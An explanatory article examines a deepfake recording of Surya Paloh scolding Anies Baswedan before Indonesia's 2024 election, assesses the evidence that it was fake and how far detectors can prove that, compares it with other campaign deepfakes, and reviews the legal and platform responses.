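# The faked recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan before Indonesia's 2024 election

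## The recording, its target and the evidence that it was fake

In January 2024, about three weeks before Indonesia's presidential election on 14 February, a video spread on Indonesian social media in which party chairman Surya Paloh seemed to scold his party's presidential candidate, Anies Baswedan, for doing badly in the polls. It was a deepfake, meaning audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) used it as one of two test cases in a national survey of voters.

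Three candidates stood for president. Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a retired general, chose as his running mate Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the eldest son of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo. Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java, ran for PDI-P, the largest party in parliament. Anies, a former governor of Jakarta, ran with Muhaimin Iskandar of the National Awakening Party (PKB).

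Paloh, a media owner, chairs the National Democratic Party, known as NasDem. He committed the party to Anies early, and explained the choice to reporters on 3 October 2022, sixteen months before the vote, according to Djawanews' *Respons Presiden Jokowi Mengetahui Anies Baswedan Jadi Capres NasDem*. Election law let only parties with a fifth of the seats in parliament, or a quarter of the national vote, nominate a candidate, so NasDem needed allies. By 1 September 2023 PKB had backed a joint ticket, according to ANTARA's *Bertemu Surya Paloh di Istana Jokowi tak bahas duet Anies Cak Imin*, and the Democratic Party was calling Anies a traitor for dropping its chairman. The Democrats switched to Prabowo, and the Islamic party PKS completed the coalition behind Anies. A listener in January 2024 therefore knew Paloh as the man who had picked Anies and who had to keep his partners content.

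Listeners also knew that Anies had trailed. In November 2023, just before the official campaign began, Muhtadi and Wihardja's interviewers asked voters to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to choose each pair. Prabowo's pair averaged 6.79, Ganjar's 5.61 and Anies's 5.39. The margins of error for Ganjar and Anies overlap slightly, so third place was not certain, but a complaint about poor survey results had some basis in fact. Black Dot Research's *Did Anies Baswedan claim to have become an online gamer* notes that Anies finished second in the election.

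### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning means training or prompting a speech model with samples of a person's voice so that it speaks any text in that voice. The maker first collects recordings of the target, which for a politician means downloading a few speeches or interviews. In a common design, an encoder reduces these samples to a list of numbers representing the voice's distinctive features, such as pitch and timbre. The maker then types a script, which the model converts into units of sound. Using the list of numbers to match the target's voice, the model predicts how much energy the speech would have at each frequency in each small slice of time. A vocoder then turns these predictions into a sound wave. Some newer systems skip the frequency predictions and predict compressed audio directly. Others start from a human performance and change only the voice.

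To fake a dialogue, the maker repeats the process with a second voice, splices the turns together, perhaps adds some room noise, and puts the audio over a picture. None of this costs much. According to Poynter (2024), a street magician in New Orleans needed only 20 minutes and one dollar to imitate President Joe Biden's voice for the recording that discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Swann (2024) notes in *Social media accounts use AI-generated audio to push 2024 election misinformation* that audio is also much cheaper to produce than video.

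In a fake made from a typed script, the voice is copied from the target, but the scriptwriter chooses the words and the model produces most of the rhythm and pronunciation. A clone can therefore have the target's voice without matching how the target speaks.

### What the two voices said, and how far they travelled

*Indonesia Elections 2024* (Rayda, 2024), a report for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, gives the dialogue in English. The imitation of Paloh begins, "Anies, your survey is always at the bottom." It then complains that the party leaders and the coalition have a headache, and asks Anies what he has to say about it. The imitation of Anies answers that he has tried his best: "During the debate, I also worked hard to get people's attention."

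Everything in the quoted exchange, including the surveys, the debates and the coalition, was known to anyone who followed the news. Neither voice mentions a private meeting, a sum of money or a name that only an insider would have known. The dialogue also seems to explain more than the speakers would need. A party chairman talking to his own candidate has little need to specify that "we party leaders" are the people with the headache, but a scriptwriter would have to make that clear to an outside audience. This is an inference from a short translated passage and shouldn't carry much weight, but it supports the same conclusion as the other evidence.

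The clip was a video, but its content was a voice recording. This format meant the maker didn't have to match the words to a visible mouth, which is the hardest part of faking a video. It also suits a story about a leak, since people don't expect a secretly taped conversation to include pictures of the speakers. Other political fakes have used the same format. In April 2024, a fabricated recording of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., circulated over images of the South China Sea. *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025) examines that episode at length.

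Rayda dates the clip's appearance to late January. Anies responded to it on 23 January, "shortly after the video surfaced", so it first appeared that day or not long before. Rayda says it appeared on "social media", without naming the platform or the account that first posted it, and that it and other campaign fakes were shared countless times through messaging apps. Muhtadi and Wihardja call it viral. Neither source gives a view count for any platform, and such a count would leave out whatever people forwarded in private chats. The survey is a better measure of reach. In early February, 23.2 percent of respondents said they had seen or heard the video before.

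Muhtadi and Wihardja suppose that the maker wanted to portray Anies as Paloh's puppet. The dialogue fits that reading, since Anies, a presidential candidate, answers Paloh like a subordinate being criticized. It fits just as well if the maker simply wanted to repeat the claim that Anies was losing and make his own side appear to admit it.

The tone is very different from how Paloh spoke to his candidate in public. At an event in Banda Aceh before the nominations closed, he politely advised Anies, with reporters present, to sharpen his message on patriotism and to be more convincing about moderate Islam, according to ANTARA's *Surya Paloh harap Anies sebagai capres bisa berikan semangat patriotisme*. However, his public remarks reveal little about how he speaks in private, and the fake was presented as a private conversation.

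The story of a disappointed Paloh also circulated without AI. The fact-checking site CekFakta examined a Facebook post claiming that he had come to see Anies's nomination as a mistake and a stupidity. The person who posted it attached part of a real Paloh speech. A similar fake scolding imitated Ganjar and Megawati Sukarnoputri, who chairs PDI-P.

### The replies of Anies and NasDem

Anies raised the matter himself at a rally in Yogyakarta on 23 January. He told the crowd that people had to be critical because "now there is AI technology which can generate audio or ..." material that can appear real. On the same day, the news site Detik ran a story headlined "Viral Video Percakapan Surya Paloh Marahi Anies, NasDem Buka Suara" (roughly, "Viral video of Surya Paloh scolding Anies, NasDem speaks up"). The headline shows that the party responded within a day or so of the clip's appearance, but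 not what it said.

In the words Rayda quotes, Anies warns about technology. He implies that the clip is fake but does not quite say that the conversation never happened. The two men knew better than anyone whether they had held this conversation, but they also had an obvious interest in disowning it. Even a flat denial would be weak evidence on its own, because a politician would reject a damaging genuine recording almost as readily as a forged one.

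The law scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the liar's dividend, the advantage a speaker gains when the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss a real recording as fake. A case from the same month raises this concern. A TikTok video supposedly contained the voices of senior officials in Batubara, a district of North Sumatra, discussing support for Prabowo and the use of village funds to help him. Diskominfo Jateng's *15 Januari 2024 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2024), a daily list of false claims hosted by Central Java's communications office, labels it a hoax and relies on a statement by the spokesman of the provincial prosecutor's office. The recording may well have been false, but the forum of officials in question normally includes the district's chief prosecutor, so the statement came from an institution with a stake in the matter.

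Indonesian outlets continued to encounter this kind of evidence after the election. When a voice like Widodo's seemed to promise a cabinet post to a candidate for governor, the former president's aide said the voice was not Widodo's, and ANTARA's *Rekaman suara mirip Joko Widodo terkait Ahmad Luthfi dipastikan hoaks* presented this as confirmation that the recording was a hoax. A denial is more persuasive when it includes a claim that could be proved false, such as where the speaker was at the time, or when someone with no stake in the matter supports it, but Anies's remark in Yogyakarta met neither condition.

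### Wording and pronunciation

Better evidence comes from experts who listened to the clip. Rayda reports that they found the voices similar to those of Paloh and Anies, but thought the word choice, pronunciation and phrasing unnatural and out of character. One would expect this from a cloned voice reading someone else's script.

Odd wording suggests that Paloh and Anies did not speak these lines, but it cannot show that a machine did, because a human mimic with a bad script would produce the same effect. Odd pronunciation is more direct evidence of synthesis, since speech models often put stress or pauses where a native speaker would not. However, a clumsy edit or a poor microphone can make a real voice sound strange too.

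Fact-checkers elsewhere have used the same method. A "leaked secret recording" of Ghana's vice president, Mahamudu Bawumia, insulting voters appeared days before Ghana's December 2024 election. PolitiFact noted that the audio did not match his natural way of speaking. Swann also advises people to listen for abnormalities in the voice and to check the claim against trustworthy sources.

Research cited in *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, indicates that voters cannot reliably detect fake speech. Experts who know a politician's habits should do better, but most of what they have heard from Paloh is public speech. The clip is presented as private, so some difference in style would be expected even if it were real. The recording was also already under suspicion when the experts listened to it. A fairer test would mix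 the clip with genuine recordings of similar quality and ask listeners who know both men, but haven't heard about the controversy, to pick out the fake. Rayda mentions no such test, and doesn't name the experts or say which words struck them as wrong.

It would still be a mistake to dismiss their judgement. A forger who imitates two speakers can get either one wrong, and the reported flaws concern both.

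### What a detector's score can prove

A synthetic-speech detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a recording was made by AI. Developers train it on many genuine and synthetic clips until it can detect statistical differences between them, some too slight to hear. A user uploads a file and gets a score, usually a percentage.

Rayda writes that free websites and applications had helped expose the campaign's fakes, including the scolding of Anies, but names no tool and gives no score for this clip. Muhtadi and Wihardja take it as established that the video is a deepfake, citing the Detik story of 23 January, and offer no forensic analysis of their own. The documented case against the recording therefore includes no detector result that others could repeat. Such results have since become ordinary evidence in Indonesia, where the communications ministry (Kementerian Komunikasi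 dan Digital) cites a probability from the detector Hive Moderation in its report on false claims, *Laporan Isu Hoaks* (2026).

The missing score matters less than most readers may assume, because even a high score is limited evidence that a recording is fake. How much it proves depends largely on the detector's false-positive rate, the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags as AI. In an invented example, a fact-checking desk receives 1,000 political recordings, of which 100 are AI-made and 900 are genuine, and its detector correctly flags 90 of the 100 fakes. The table shows the results for three false-positive rates.

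| False-positive rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Share of flagged recordings that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |

At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, a flag from a detector that catches nine fakes in ten is right only half the time, because genuine recordings outnumber fakes nine to one and the detector flags as many of them as it does fakes. If half of the 1,000 recordings were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 genuine recordings, and a flag would be right 90 percent of the time. How much a score proves therefore depends on how suspicious the recording was before it was tested. The strange phrasing in the Paloh clip had already raised suspicion, so a high score from a decent detector would have considerably strengthened the case that it was fake, but the same score would prove little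 about a clip with no other evidence against it.

The abundance of free detectors makes this worse. Suppose someone runs a genuine recording through four detectors, each with a 10 percent false-positive rate and independent errors. The chance that at least one flags it as fake is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. By publishing only the highest score, that person could make the genuine recording look fake. Detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same errors, which would lower that figure but would also make agreement among the four weaker evidence than agreement among independent detectors.

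Detectors also miss fakes. In March 2024, Poynter ran the fake Biden call through four free online tools. Investigators had already established that the call was AI-generated, but only one tool indicated that it probably was. The experts Poynter consulted said that nobody should rely on such tools alone. One clip is too small a sample to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a low score doesn't prove a recording is real. Recordings shared on messaging apps are even harder to assess, because each round of compression can remove the fine detail that detectors rely on. Tools trained mainly on English may also make more errors on Indonesian speech.

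These error rates apply only to the tools tested, at the time of testing. A result from early 2024 would be weak evidence now without the tool's name, its version and the tested file.

### The missing original and the unknown maker

Fact-checkers can often find the material a fake was made from, which lets anyone compare the two without relying on a denial, a judgment about the voice or a detector's score. In the same week as the scolding recording, a TikTok video claimed that the anti-corruption agency had named Anies a suspect and that he had withdrawn from the race. It included a picture of him handcuffed in a detainee's orange vest. Diskominfo Jateng's *26 Januari 2024 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2024) matches the picture to a December 2020 news photograph of a former social affairs minister, Juliari Batubara. Later that year, a 15-second video showed a former health minister, Terawan Agus Putranto,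 promoting a milk product for joint pain, apparently with a cloned voice and altered lips. Annie Lab's *False* (2024) traced the video to a 2019 speech in which he mentions no products.

That method is of little use when the maker has synthesised the whole conversation, because the voice samples may come from any number of speeches, none of which contains the scolding. The lack of an original is therefore to be expected if the dialogue was cloned, but a genuine secret recording could also circulate for weeks without its source coming forward. A longer version, the phone that made the recording, or a third person who was in the room would be evidence that it was authentic. Neither Rayda nor Muhtadi and Wihardja mention any such evidence.

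It is sometimes possible to trace a synthetic recording to its first upload. In January 2026, a supposedly leaked recording of Donald Trump talking about the Epstein files and Venezuela was spreading on Facebook. *This isn’t leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela* (Briceño, 2026) traced it to a TikTok post from November 2025 and identified the tool used to make it as Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Doing the same for the Paloh clip would require finding the earliest post, ideally one with a watermark or from an account that had published other AI dialogues.

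The published accounts of the Paloh recording don't identify who made it, who first uploaded it or what tool was used. The campaign teams of all three candidates denied to CNA that they were using AI to spread disinformation, whether to help themselves or to smear an opponent. These denials are weak evidence because the campaigns had an interest in making them. But the content of the recording gives no grounds for blaming a rival campaign either. Both of Anies's opponents stood to gain from it, and so did their supporters, any of whom could have made it alone in an evening.

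## Other AI fakes in the same campaign

Between October 2023 and the election, Indonesians also came across deepfakes of President Widodo speaking Mandarin, of Prabowo and Anies speaking Arabic, of the late President Suharto urging people to vote for his old party, and of Megawati scolding Ganjar on the phone. Some makers altered a real speech and others invented a whole event, which largely determined how easy the fake was to disprove.

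### Widodo speaking Mandarin

In October 2023, an 80-second video appeared on YouTube that seemed to show Widodo giving a speech in fluent Mandarin. Rayda calls it the earliest politically charged AI fake of the election. The first upload soon disappeared, but critics of the president kept sharing copies on messaging services.

The maker had taken real footage of Widodo at a gala dinner in the United States in 2015 and changed the language he was speaking. Software that does this typically transcribes the speech, translates the text and reads the translation aloud in a clone of the speaker's voice. Some programs also redraw the lips to match the new sounds.

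Kominfo, the communications ministry at the time, exposed the video as fake on 26 October. Lahur (2023) reports in *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake* that officials matched it to footage the U.S.-Indonesia Society had put on YouTube in November 2015. The pictures were identical, but Widodo was not speaking Mandarin in the original. Lahur says he was speaking Indonesian, while Rayda and UMS's *What is Deepfake?* say English.

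The video revived an old attack on Widodo. During the 2019 election, hoaxes accused him of being ethnic Chinese, a communist and hostile to Islam, according to The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi deepfakes*. He could not run again in 2024, but on 22 October 2023 he had given his blessing to the candidacy of his son Gibran, so damage to Widodo's reputation could also hurt Gibran. *Analisis Pesan Propaganda selama Pilpres 2024 di X* (Pambudi, Prajarto and Irawanto, 2025) describes a 44-second copy posted on X on 26 October. The caption presented it as Widodo showing his true self. The account mostly criticised his government and praised Anies's ticket.

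The caption shows what that user wanted, but the maker of the Mandarin video may have had a different purpose. People were already imitating Widodo's voice with AI for fun. In April 2023, an AI "cover" in which he seemed to sing the pop song "Asmalibrasi" drew more than five million views on Twitter, and The Jakarta Post found dozens of similar covers on YouTube. The Mandarin video could have started as a similar joke, or as a demonstration of a translation tool, before Widodo's opponents began using it.

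### Prabowo and Anies speaking Arabic

In November 2023 two more videos showed Anies and Prabowo each giving part of a speech in Arabic, a language neither man speaks. The 18-second Anies clip shows him at a lectern with the NasDem logo. *Visual Criminology Analysis of Political Hoax Content in Indonesia Using "AI Technology"* (Pardede and Ramailis, 2025) traces the footage to a party rally in Jakarta on 16 July 2023, where he spoke Indonesian. The Prabowo footage came from a symposium on geopolitics at the defence ministry on 2 November, where he also spoke Indonesian. Fact-checkers had exposed the altered version by 9 November, a week later.

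The news site Kompas and the civil society group Mafindo (the Indonesian Anti-Defamation Community) did most of the checking. Mafindo publishes its fact-checks on its site TurnBackHoax. Like Kominfo, both found the original speech and compared it with the fake. Nobody has publicly identified who made either video.

One TikTok user posted a copy of the Prabowo video with a caption saying that Prabowo could speak Arabic even without AI editing, according to Diskominfo Jateng's *09 November 2023 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2023). Unless the user was joking, this is the most direct evidence of intent to deceive in any of these cases. But again, it concerns the person who posted that copy, who may not have made the video.

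Both videos helped the men they imitated. Nuurianti Jalli, who studies disinformation in Southeast Asia, told The Conversation that Indonesians see fluent Arabic as a good sign in a Muslim leader. The Anies video drew more than two million views, and users called him "really smart" and "very intelligent", according to an AFP report in Sinar Daily. Muhtadi and Wihardja suppose the Prabowo video was meant to make him more popular with Muslim voters. More of their respondents believed it than believed the recording of Anies being scolded.

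People have less reason to deny a fake that flatters them than one that attacks them. NasDem had good reason to deny the Paloh recording quickly, and it did. A candidate whom a fake shows speaking fluent Arabic is the person best placed to correct it, but he benefits from staying quiet.

### Suharto campaigning for Golkar

Golkar was Suharto's political vehicle during his 32 years in power. On 7 January 2024 its deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted a video on Instagram and X in which Suharto, who died in 2008, seemed to campaign for the party. (BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* gives the date once as 6 January and once as Sunday, which was the 7th. Pambudi and colleagues also give the 7th.)

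The video lasts almost three minutes. A figure in a batik shirt, with Suharto's face and voice, introduces himself as the country's second president and asks viewers to elect Golkar's candidates to parliament. He then praises Widodo and Widodo's predecessor, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, for carrying on his vision. Golkar and Yudhoyono's Democratic Party both backed Prabowo, who is Suharto's former son-in-law, so the praise probably helped Prabowo's ticket as well as Golkar. The published accounts don't trace the video to any particular speech.

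Erwin's caption stated that the Suharto video was made with AI, so nobody had to expose it as fake. BenarNews reports that it drew at least 4.5 million views, and cites an Indonesian news report that the party itself produced it. Some users were still angry. One asked where Erwin's morality was, and another called the video "clearly a lie". Viewers could learn from the label that Suharto never spoke these words, but labeling the video didn't resolve the complaint that a party had invented an endorsement from a dead man who couldn't consent to it.

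A label can also be lost when a video is copied. Erwin posted the video on Instagram and X, but Voice of America credited a TikTok account when it showed the video in February. Copies were therefore circulating apart from his post, possibly without his caption.

Prabowo's opponents also used AI to depict the dead. On 27 December 2023, an X account posted a video in which AI had animated a photograph of Elang Mulya Lesmana, a student killed in May 1998, and added a voice so that he seemed to tell his own story. Pambudi and colleagues interpret the video as an attack on Prabowo, whom critics blame for abuses against student activists when he was a senior officer under Suharto. They say anyone could expose the fake by finding the original photograph.

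### Megawati scolding Ganjar

The closest match to the Paloh recording is a fake phone call in which Megawati harshly reprimands Ganjar. Baraputri writes in *AI Deepfakes Pose Threat to Elections Worldwide*, a script for Voice of America, that Mafindo exposed the call on TurnBackHoax. Baraputri doesn't quote the call, name who posted it or explain how Mafindo reached its verdict.

The two scripts can therefore be compared only in outline. In both, a party leader privately berates the party's presidential candidate. Each fake makes the candidate look weak and at the mercy of his patron, and each fits a story that his opponents were already telling. Muhtadi and Wihardja's survey, for example, included the claim that Ganjar would be Megawati's puppet if elected. Without the wording of the Megawati fake, it is impossible to tell whether it also included complaints about polls and debates, or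 whether one script drew on the other.

The Paloh recording was on Instagram by 21 January 2024, judging by a post that Pardede and Ramailis cite, and NasDem denied it on X the next day. The Megawati call existed by 8 February, the date of Baraputri's script, but could have first appeared much earlier. These dates don't show which came first, so the Megawati call could have been the model for the Paloh recording or an imitation of it. The same person could also have made both.

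If one person made the fakes attacking both Anies and Ganjar, that person most likely favoured Prabowo. The full 57-second Paloh recording also suggests a Prabowo supporter, because it ends with the imitation of Paloh praising Gibran, Prabowo's running mate. This makes a supporter of Ganjar a less likely author. It doesn't implicate Prabowo's campaign, since a fan or a joker could have written the line.

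### Where the Paloh recording fits

The table sorts the fakes by whether their makers or sharers meant to deceive, whether they attacked or flattered, and whether the maker is known. The entries on deception are judgements based on how people presented the material, because no maker except Erwin, in his caption, has explained a motive.

| Fake | Meant to deceive? | Attack or flattery | Maker known? |
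|---|---|---|---|
| Widodo in Mandarin | Some sharers did; maker's aim unclear | Attack on Widodo | No |
| Anies in Arabic | Probably | Flattery of Anies | No |
| Prabowo in Arabic | Probably; one caption denied the use of AI | Flattery of Prabowo | No |
| Suharto for Golkar | No; the caption disclosed AI | Flattery of Golkar and its allies | Yes, reportedly Golkar |
| Megawati and Ganjar | Probably | Attack on Ganjar | No |
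| Paloh and Anies | Probably | Attack on Anies, with praise for Gibran | No |

Like the Megawati call, the Paloh recording was an anonymous attack presented as a leak. Both depicted invented events, so fact-checkers had no original footage to find, unlike with the Mandarin and Arabic speeches.

The Paloh recording also seems to have spread further than the Arabic videos. Pardede and Ramailis give the following counts for one popular post of each.

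| Post | Likes | Shares | Shares per 100 likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh and Anies | 386,200 | 45,800 | 11.9 |
| Anies in Arabic | 121,000 | 7,646 | 6.3 |
| Prabowo in Arabic | 64,900 | 2,244 | 3.5 |

People who liked the Paloh recording were apparently more likely to share it, as one might expect of gossip. But these counts come from single posts and kept growing after the fact-checks came out, and other copies may have had more or fewer likes and shares. People also share things that amuse them or that they want to mock, so Pardede and Ramailis go too far in treating large numbers of likes and shares as a sign that readers believed a hoax.

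The Megawati call isn't in the study. The researchers searched TurnBackHoax for "artificial intelligence" and its Indonesian equivalent, found 91 items, and kept six political hoaxes from January 2023 to September 2024 that had at least 150 likes and 50 shares. The call may have had too few likes or shares, or the search may have missed it.

### Was 2024 the first election with deepfakes?

AFP's fact-checkers concluded that the 2024 election was Indonesia's first to feature deepfakes, according to a Sinar Daily report. Mafindo's co-founder Aribowo Sasmito said in the same report, "We did not see deepfake disinformation in early 2023."

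In July 2022, according to The Jakarta Post, a deepfake video showed Anies supporting an employee of the charity Aksi Cepat Tanggap who was accused of embezzling donations. The newspaper described the video as an apparent attempt to discredit Anies. But it gave the video only one sentence and did not explain who had identified it as a deepfake or how, so it may have been an ordinary edit.

Even if AI did make the video, AFP's claim still holds. The newspaper described Anies as a presidential hopeful, and he was hoping to win the 2024 election. The video would mean that the first deepfake of that election appeared 19 months before the vote. Refuting the claim would require a deepfake from the 2019 election or from a regional election before 2024.

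The July 2022 video counts against the broader idea that political deepfakes reached Indonesia only in late 2023. Sasmito's recollections are not a precise guide to the date. The Jakarta Post's *Victims swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025) quotes him as saying in March 2025 that his team had started to see deepfake videos "since last year", but he had written TurnBackHoax's check of the Anies video in November 2023. He was discussing scams and may have meant only scam deepfakes.

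Despite the new technology, the government counted fewer misinformation issues before the 2024 vote (204) than in 2019 (714), a member of the General Elections Commission (KPU) told AFP. Experts credited a less divisive race, better monitoring and a public that knew more about misinformation.

### The disputed Widodo recording in Central Java

By the regional elections of November 2024, people could take a suspicious recording of a politician for another AI fake. In one recording about the Central Java governor's race, a voice like Widodo's seemed to say that if Ahmad Luthfi won, he would join Prabowo's cabinet and leave the governorship to Kaesang Pangarep, Widodo's youngest son. The post played the audio over a photograph of Widodo meeting Luthfi and his running mate. The story would have hurt all of them because it made Luthfi look like a placeholder for Widodo's family.

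Antara's *Rekaman suara mirip Jokowi terkait Ahmad Luthfi dipastikan hoaks* gives only one piece of evidence against the recording, a denial by Widodo's aide, who spoke when Luthfi was already ahead in the provisional count. The report cites no forensic test, original recording or independent listener. It never mentions AI, and nobody has shown that AI made the recording.

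## What election authorities, the government and platforms did

Indonesia had no law specifically on political deepfakes when the Paloh recording appeared. Officials had to rely on older rules about campaigning, defamation and online content, most of which were useful only if someone could identify the person responsible.

### The rules in January 2024

The KPU, which writes the campaign rules, had decided not to regulate AI in campaigning. Suhenda (2023), in *KPU won’t regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies*, reported in June 2023 that the commission considered AI beyond its remit. Campaigns could use it as long as they broke no existing law.

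The most relevant existing law was the 2017 election law, which bars candidates from attacking an opponent. Rayda writes that officials can apply this ban to an AI smear only if they prove that people directly linked to a campaign team made and spread it. The law also defines campaigning narrowly. Article 1(35), quoted in the Constitutional Court ruling *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023*, covers persuasion by election participants or people they appoint. A fan who makes a fake on his own initiative is not campaigning under this definition, even if the fake helps his candidate.

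Bawaslu, the election supervisory agency, handles campaign violations, but nobody had been named as the maker of the Paloh recording, so it had no one whose links to a campaign it could investigate. Even if a Prabowo supporter made the recording, that person did not necessarily work for him.

Khoirunnisa Nur Agustyati, who runs the election non-profit Perludem, told Rayda that other laws could punish the makers of such fakes. She meant the law on electronic information and transactions and the penal code, which criminalise libel, slander and disinformation. Neither requires a link to a campaign. But a defamation charge fits this recording poorly, because the imitation of Paloh complains about poor survey results, which Anies really had, and does not accuse him of a crime. Paloh has as much reason to complain as Anies, since the fake makes him sound like a bully.

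Article 35 of the information law fits the case better. It forbids creating or altering electronic information to make it seem authentic, whether or not the words insult anyone. Prosecutors would still need a suspect, and probably a complaint. Yuniar A. writes in *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes* that the authorities cannot prosecute someone for a hoax unless somebody reports a crime or a loss. Anies, Paloh or NasDem would therefore have had to go to the police.

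Kominfo also issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023. *Ancaman Deepfake* (Priadi, Hanura and Pratomo, 2026) identifies it as Circular No. 9 of 2023, dated 19 December, and notes that it is not legally binding. Rayda gives the date as 22 December, which may be when the ministry publicised it. Kominfo's legal magazine describes the circular as guidance for organisations and companies that use AI. It might have influenced a company selling voice-cloning software, but it didn't apply to a private person using that software. In early February 2024 the government was still drafting rules for ordinary users.

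On 21 January 2024, all 18 parties, the three presidential campaigns, Bawaslu and civil society groups signed a voluntary code on social media use. They promised non-violent, fact-based online campaigns, but the code had no legal force. The recording was on Instagram by that day. Kulachada Chaipipat, an adviser to the fact-checking group Cofact Thailand, describes the code in an article for Thai PBS World. The Swiss-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue drafted the code, partly modelling it on a 2023 Thai code.

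The anonymous forger had not signed the code, but it could have been more useful against people who shared the recording. If a party official had posted the recording, monitoring groups could have pointed to the party's signature and demanded a correction. The published accounts do not name any official who did so.

### General promises and takedown figures

Bawaslu's chairman, Rahmat Bagja, told Rayda that his agency was working with Kominfo and the platforms to have election disinformation "swiftly taken down". He said its staff were monitoring videos and deciding which were hoaxes. He was describing the agency's work in general and cited no decision about the Paloh recording.

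Since 2018, Kominfo had used a crawler called AIS to search the internet for pornography, hate speech, false news and other content the ministry considered harmful. When the ministry confirmed a problem, it ordered the provider to remove the content within 48 hours. Its staff also acted on reports from the public.

The procedure works best when officials already know that something is false. In The Jakarta Post's *Hoaxes and AI* (2023), deputy minister Nezar Patria said the ministry could take some content down directly. If a post's accuracy or legality was disputed, the ministry would first consult the relevant parties, and would remove the post if there was a legal decision against it.

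The Paloh recording would probably have started in this disputed category, since officials had little evidence at first beyond NasDem's denial. Usman Kansong, a director general at Kominfo, told Yuniar A. that the ministry had no specific technology for identifying deepfakes.

According to Yuniar A., the ministry counted 3,235 election hoaxes on social media and search engines from July 2023 onwards and had 1,971 of them, or 61 percent, removed. VOI's *Wamenkominfo Affirms Kominfo's Commitment In Eradicating Hoaxes For The 2024 Election* gives a much smaller government count of 204 misinformation issues for the year from January 2023. An issue is probably one false claim, while the larger figure probably counts separate posts, although the periods also differ. Neither total shows how many items were deepfakes or how many people had seen a post before it was removed.

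### No documented action against the recording

Official bodies published verdicts on individual hoaxes in the same week. Diskominfo Jateng's *22 Januari 2024 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2024) has five entries, its *23 Januari 2024 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2024) has four, and its list for 26 January has six. Of these 15 entries, six concern presidential or vice-presidential candidates, but none concerns the Paloh recording.

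The lists mostly repeat verdicts that fact-checkers had published a day or a few days earlier. NasDem denied the recording on 22 January, so an entry would be expected on 24 or 25 January. The recording's absence from the other three lists therefore doesn't show that officials ignored it.

The clearest official acknowledgement came after the election, when Usman named Paloh and Anies, along with Widodo, among the political figures whose likenesses had been misused in deepfakes. He also said that in Indonesian deepfakes the voice usually sounds like the person's but the content doesn't match their character, which is close to what experts had said about this recording. He did not say that Kominfo had asked any platform to remove the recording.

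Rayda's report, published on 4 February, also does not mention a takedown request, a complaint to Bawaslu or a police case. No public record shows that either man complained or that the ministry included the clip in a batch of removals, though both could have happened without reporters knowing.

Kulachada writes that the campaign's AI clips, including the scolding of Anies, had reached millions of people "before being taken down", but she doesn't say which clips were removed, by whom or when. Her remark is true of the first upload of Widodo's Mandarin speech. It is harder to reconcile with the most popular documented post of the Paloh recording, which was still collecting likes after fact-checks had appeared.

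### TikTok and Instagram

TikTok's guidelines at the time required users to label realistic scenes made or altered with AI, and banned AI-made depictions of public figures in endorsements. An unlabelled copy of the recording would probably have broken the labelling rule, and its praise for Gibran might have counted as an endorsement. But there is no public record of TikTok removing or labelling the clip, and the earliest documented copy was on Instagram.

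Meta, which owns Instagram, had a weaker rule for this kind of fake. Its manipulated media policy covered AI-altered video that made people appear to say things they never said, but not audio. The company's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, criticised the omission on 5 February 2024, nine days before Indonesia voted. The Paloh clip didn't fit neatly into either category, because it was a video but only the voices made it deceptive. There is no public record of how Meta classified it or whether anyone there reviewed it.

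NasDem, Anies and the press were left to rebut the recording. After the Mandarin video, the communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, had told reporters that the media needed to help fend off political hoaxes, according to VOI.

### Flattering fakes and the case against a broad ban

Titi Anggraini, an election-law expert at the University of Indonesia, saw a different legal gap. She told Rayda that the law barred material that defames a candidate, provokes unrest or threatens violence. The Arabic speeches and the Suharto video did none of these. "These contents are indeed disinformation," she said, but they were "not defaming or attacking anyone".

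She was right about the election law. Oddly, it could make a crude insult illegal but not a convincing fake that wins a candidate thousands of votes. The gap may be smaller in criminal law, because Article 35 of the information law doesn't require an insult. But a case over an Arabic speech would be difficult to build when the candidate it depicts doesn't want to complain. A case over the Suharto video would be even harder, because its caption disclosed the use of AI.

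The gap Titi described concerns flattering material. The Paloh recording mostly falls outside that gap because it attacked Anies. Only the ending, which praises Gibran, resembles flattering material. Anonymity, rather than the gap, protected the recording's maker.

Lawmakers could close the gap Titi identified by banning all false content about candidates, but somebody would have to decide what is false, often within days and without good evidence. The ministry in effect admitted this difficulty in Nezar's description of disputed content. A broad ban would also catch jokes, such as the AI covers in which Widodo seemed to sing pop songs, unless it carefully exempted satire. Honest people could hesitate to share a genuine leak if they risked punishment for being wrong about it.

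Officials who judge whether a claim is false may also have an interest in the answer. In May 2026 the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called a video by the opposition figure Amien Rais a hoax and announced legal steps. VOI's *Minister of Communication Meutya Tegaskan Tuduhan Amien Rais soal Prabowo Hoaks* quotes her as saying that the video had no factual basis and was an attempt to degrade the dignity of the head of state, Prabowo, in whose government she serves. Whether or not Amien's allegations were true, she treated a question of fact and an insult to the president as part of the same offence. A wider ban would give ministers more opportunities to do this during an election.

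A narrower rule would require campaigns to label synthetic images and voices. It would not affect satire or honest mistakes by ordinary users, and Bawaslu would know whom to hold responsible. It would do little about fakes made by people with no connection to a campaign.

### The 2025 ruling on candidates' pictures

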